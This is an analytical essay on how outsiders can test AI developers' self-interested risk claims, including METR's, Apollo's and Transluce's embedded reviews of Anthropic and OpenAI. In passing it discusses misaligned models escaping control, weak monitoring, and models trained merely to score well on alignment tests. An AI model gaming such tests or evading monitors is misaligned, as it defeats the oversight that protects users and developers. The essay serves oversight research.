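The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A developer that wants a rule 0.1 looser than the legislator does would report high danger only when the danger is between 0.7 and 1, so the right response to that report is 0.85. The same report from a developer that wants stricter rules could mean a danger anywhere from 0.3 to 1. A company's warning about a product it is trying to sell therefore deserves more weight than its warning about a rival's product, and the reverse is true of its reassurances.

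The model is too pessimistic in some ways. It describes a single conversation, but a company that talks to officials for years has a reputation to lose, and outsiders can eventually check some of what it told them. The model is also too optimistic in assuming that the legislator knows how biased the developer is. Anthropic earns money both from selling Claude and from a reputation for caution, and even its own executives might struggle to work out which way these incentives push them overall.

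### Costs and admissions

Outsiders can learn more from a costly signal, but it is convincing only if the cost would deter a company that didn't mean it. Even a large cost may not do that. Suppose a three-month delay would lose a developer $220 million in sales. A developer that sincerely feared the launch might accept the loss. One that only wanted publicity worth $50 million would refuse it, so the delay would be good evidence of sincerity. If the publicity were worth $300 million, both would delay and outsiders would learn very little.

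American law has a related idea. Courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits some from witnesses who can't testify. These include statements so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them.

Two admissions in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report look like statements of this kind. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap involving its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. The classifier gap is the better evidence of candour, because admitting to it does not help sell a safety product. The higher risk rating is more ambiguous, because it could worry customers but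 also supports Anthropic's case that AI needs regulation.

### Six tests, and how each can fail

The most popular test is whether the company gives anything up, but it is also the easiest to argue about selectively. When Amodei defended Anthropic's record to Nathan Calvin in October, he cited its support for California's SB 53 at a time when, he wrote, AI regulation was very unpopular. Calvin's list of evidence on the other side, which Mowshowitz reproduces, included $500 billion in computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called those items ordinary business. Both lists are accurate as far as they go, but neither man had a neutral way to choose what to include. Even a clear sacrifice proves only that a company believes what it says, and that belief may still be false.

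Outsiders can also ask whether the rule binds the company proposing it, and whether that company can later rewrite it. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Not For Private Gain found a similar weakness at OpenAI, which has two safety frameworks. In the older one, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous ability, and to work with outside testers. The newer one, from May 2026, was written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and OpenAI can face penalties for breaking it. It leaves out the promise to stop and makes outside testing something OpenAI "may" do. Calvin accused Anthropic of writing a weaker version for legal compliance before OpenAI did.

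Both companies promise most where nobody can punish them for breaking a promise, but a sincere company's lawyers would also cut promises from any document that carried fines. OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level, as the older framework led people to expect. A rule can bind the company that wants it and still hurt its rivals more, as with the proposed limits on the pace of AI development.

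Private conduct is harder to fake than public statements. Anthropic's August risk report has a public version and a longer private one, which METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was able to read. According to the public version, AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic reportedly thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

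The two versions don't contradict each other, but the public one sounds more certain and more comforting. That is awkward for Anthropic, but it also counts against the theory that the company exaggerates danger to attract attention, since here it used the more alarming wording in its private report. This test is limited because outsiders see private papers only after a leak, a lawsuit or an invitation, and whoever releases them decides what to include, as OpenAI did with Sutskever's 2016 email.

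Outsiders can learn much more by checking the danger itself than by studying the developer's motives. In the earlier example, a legislator's estimate that the model was dangerous rose to 27% after a biased developer's warning. Suppose an independent laboratory then tests the model, and its tests are right 80% of the time whether the model is dangerous or safe. A finding of danger would raise the estimate to 60%, and a finding of no danger would lower it to about 9%. Either result would change the estimate more than the developer's warning did.

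But there may be no good test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Demanding proof can also be a way to delay action. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who advised Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

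Outsiders can also look for a remedy that would work about as well but earn the company less. If a developer restricts a model to vetted customers because criminals might misuse it, a neutral body could do the vetting, or the developer could sell access at cost. A company that rejects such options without giving a reason deserves suspicion, but companies often have one. For example, no neutral body was ready to choose Mythos Preview's users in April 2026. Outsiders also tend to underestimate how much time an alternative would take and how much it would reduce safety, because they don't have to run it.

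The last test is whether a company keeps its position when its interests change. OpenAI's decision to publish some weights after DeepSeek's success suggests that danger was never its whole reason for keeping models closed. Anthropic's support for export controls on chips to China has not faced this test, because the controls still hold back its competitors. But facts change along with interests. Models became more profitable and more dangerous over the same years, so a company that grew more secretive may have been responding to either change.

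### Do the usual remedies work?

Medicine has decades of experience with experts whose employers profit from their conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
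|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. That is a good reason to give sponsored research less weight, but not to ignore it. The result on harms is too uncertain to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

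The sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on most standard measures of method, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed the bias. It may come from choices made before a study begins or after it ends, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or not publishing unwelcome results.

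Drug companies are biased towards reassurance, so the review is a better guide to developers' claims that a model is safe than to their warnings. The review may also understate the problem in AI, because independent researchers can usually run their own trial of a drug that is on sale but can't test a model that a developer keeps in-house. Many independent AI researchers also have ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, in which most of the computer science academics examined had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

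Disclosure costs less than an independent study, but it can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students saw several jars of coins briefly from a distance, then guessed their value with advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the students guessing learned about the second incentive.

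| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers more biased, raising their average advice by $4. It also made the people guessing more sceptical, so their guesses averaged $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35. But the extra $2.67 they subtracted did not offset the $4 increase in the advice, so their guesses ended up higher than without disclosure.

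Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, and because they may feel it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned. The participants were students playing for small sums with strangers, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to companies and senators. Disclosure can also help when advisers are free to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose were more likely to turn down the conflicting incentive. An AI developer can't easily do that, because its business is selling access to its models.

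### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If disclosure does little, someone independent has to examine the evidence. METR has done this most extensively with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's argument that its models, as of July, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks that argument into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that Anthropic would probably stop harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about.

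METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

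The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such criticism to be published weeks before it sold shares to the public. But even an unused veto damages a review system, because readers can't know whether a harsher review was blocked.

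METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under a looser arrangement before the model's release in September, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

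All of these reviews test whether Anthropic is too reassuring. That is the more urgent error to catch if the danger is real, but the conflict of interest can also lead a developer to exaggerate. No evaluator has a comparable assignment to check whether a developer has overstated the danger of publishing a model's weights.

### Working inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, as Amodei had promised in September. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and report their conclusions. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

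Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks. Under the new terms, it can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, responded that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

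The first large result came on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and included about fifteen staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase.

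The calls for regulation rest partly on the acceleration of AI research, which Amodei had given as a main reason to slow down. METR, an outside group, has now found that this acceleration is probably real. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

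Readers can't check how METR reached its estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, but not the evidence itself.

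Anthropic's reason for the redactions illustrates the conflict of interest. Information that would speed up a rival is a trade secret, and if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing it is also a safety risk. The commercial and safety reasons for withholding it are both plausible, and they would justify the same redactions.

Outsiders can test the safety argument for the redactions by looking for a less profitable way to address the same risk. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Refusing to give the report to a committee of politicians is defensible,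 since a leak could not be undone. But the British government's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models, and it could read the full report in confidence without helping any competitor. If Anthropic also refused to share the report with the institute, the safety explanation would look much weaker.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the arrangement began that METR would not be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

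The comparison with accountants is fair about friendships but overlooks a difference in payment. Accountants take fees from the companies they audit, while METR took no fee from Anthropic for this work. METR also has other funding, and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its reviews have not seemed lenient towards friends either.

Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. It cannot fine the company, delay a model or demand a document. During the autumn assessment Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money from the developer. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would remove that pressure. Amodei's November proposal for mandatory embedded evaluators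 could do the same if the final text let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators.

### OpenAI's terms

Altman matched Amodei's pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms were narrower than the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

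| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the developer can keep out of print | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
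| What the evaluator can reveal about its limits | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | Redactions, and OpenAI's refusals to confirm what staff said | Which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will look at one or more models that OpenAI uses only in-house, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about them. This is a serious gap, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the SSC, the nonprofit committee that can stop a release, and can also take disputes there. That makes the committee a much better-informed check on OpenAI, provided its part-time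 members have time to read what they receive.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, accepted a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it may disclose any refusal to confirm and how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz was pleased with OpenAI's choice of partners but thought the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

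OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication. That is reasonable while engineers repair a flaw that others could exploit. A delay past the model's launch would be less reasonable, because customers and officials would be relying on the model without knowing what the evaluators had found.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has the least independent role of the four. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might later buy it.

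Within three weeks, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

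Outsiders can't tell who is right about the scope without seeing the contract. They know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called that right an essential part of the agreement. The right mattered because an evaluator that couldn't disclose its limits would have made OpenAI look more credible regardless of how much it had been able to examine.

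### The tests applied to four cases

The six tests can't be combined into one score because they measure different things. What a company gives up and how it behaves in private are evidence of its sincerity, while an outside check is evidence of whether the danger is real. A company can pass all of those tests and still have chosen a remedy that serves the company better than it serves the public. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September 2026, several tests have no answer yet because OpenAI has published so little.

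| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Calls for regulation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company give up? | Little, since it had no product to sell | Wider sales, though vetted customers paid high prices | At least a few weeks of sales | Little so far, but a binding slowdown could be expensive |
| Does the rule bind the company? | Yes, but OpenAI set and changed the timetable | Yes, but Anthropic could lift it at will | Yes, under OpenAI's own standards | Yes, along with its rivals |
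| Does private conduct match? | Mostly: the founders had discussed withholding dangerous work since 2015 | Apparently: Amodei gave officials a similar warning | Unknown | Partly: Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than Amodei's later essay |
| Could outsiders check the danger? | Partly, through chosen partners and later copies | Largely, through British government tests and the attack on HAWK | No, since OpenAI has not published the scores | Partly: METR found faster research, but the key evidence is secret |
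| Would a less profitable remedy do? | A fixed release date might have | A neutral body might have chosen the users | None is obvious, since the delay earned OpenAI little | Perhaps, if government chose and paid the evaluators |
| Did the position survive a change of interests? | Partly: OpenAI published GPT-2 after taking investors, then kept GPT-3 closed | Unclear: Anthropic sold a similar model two months later, with more safeguards | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
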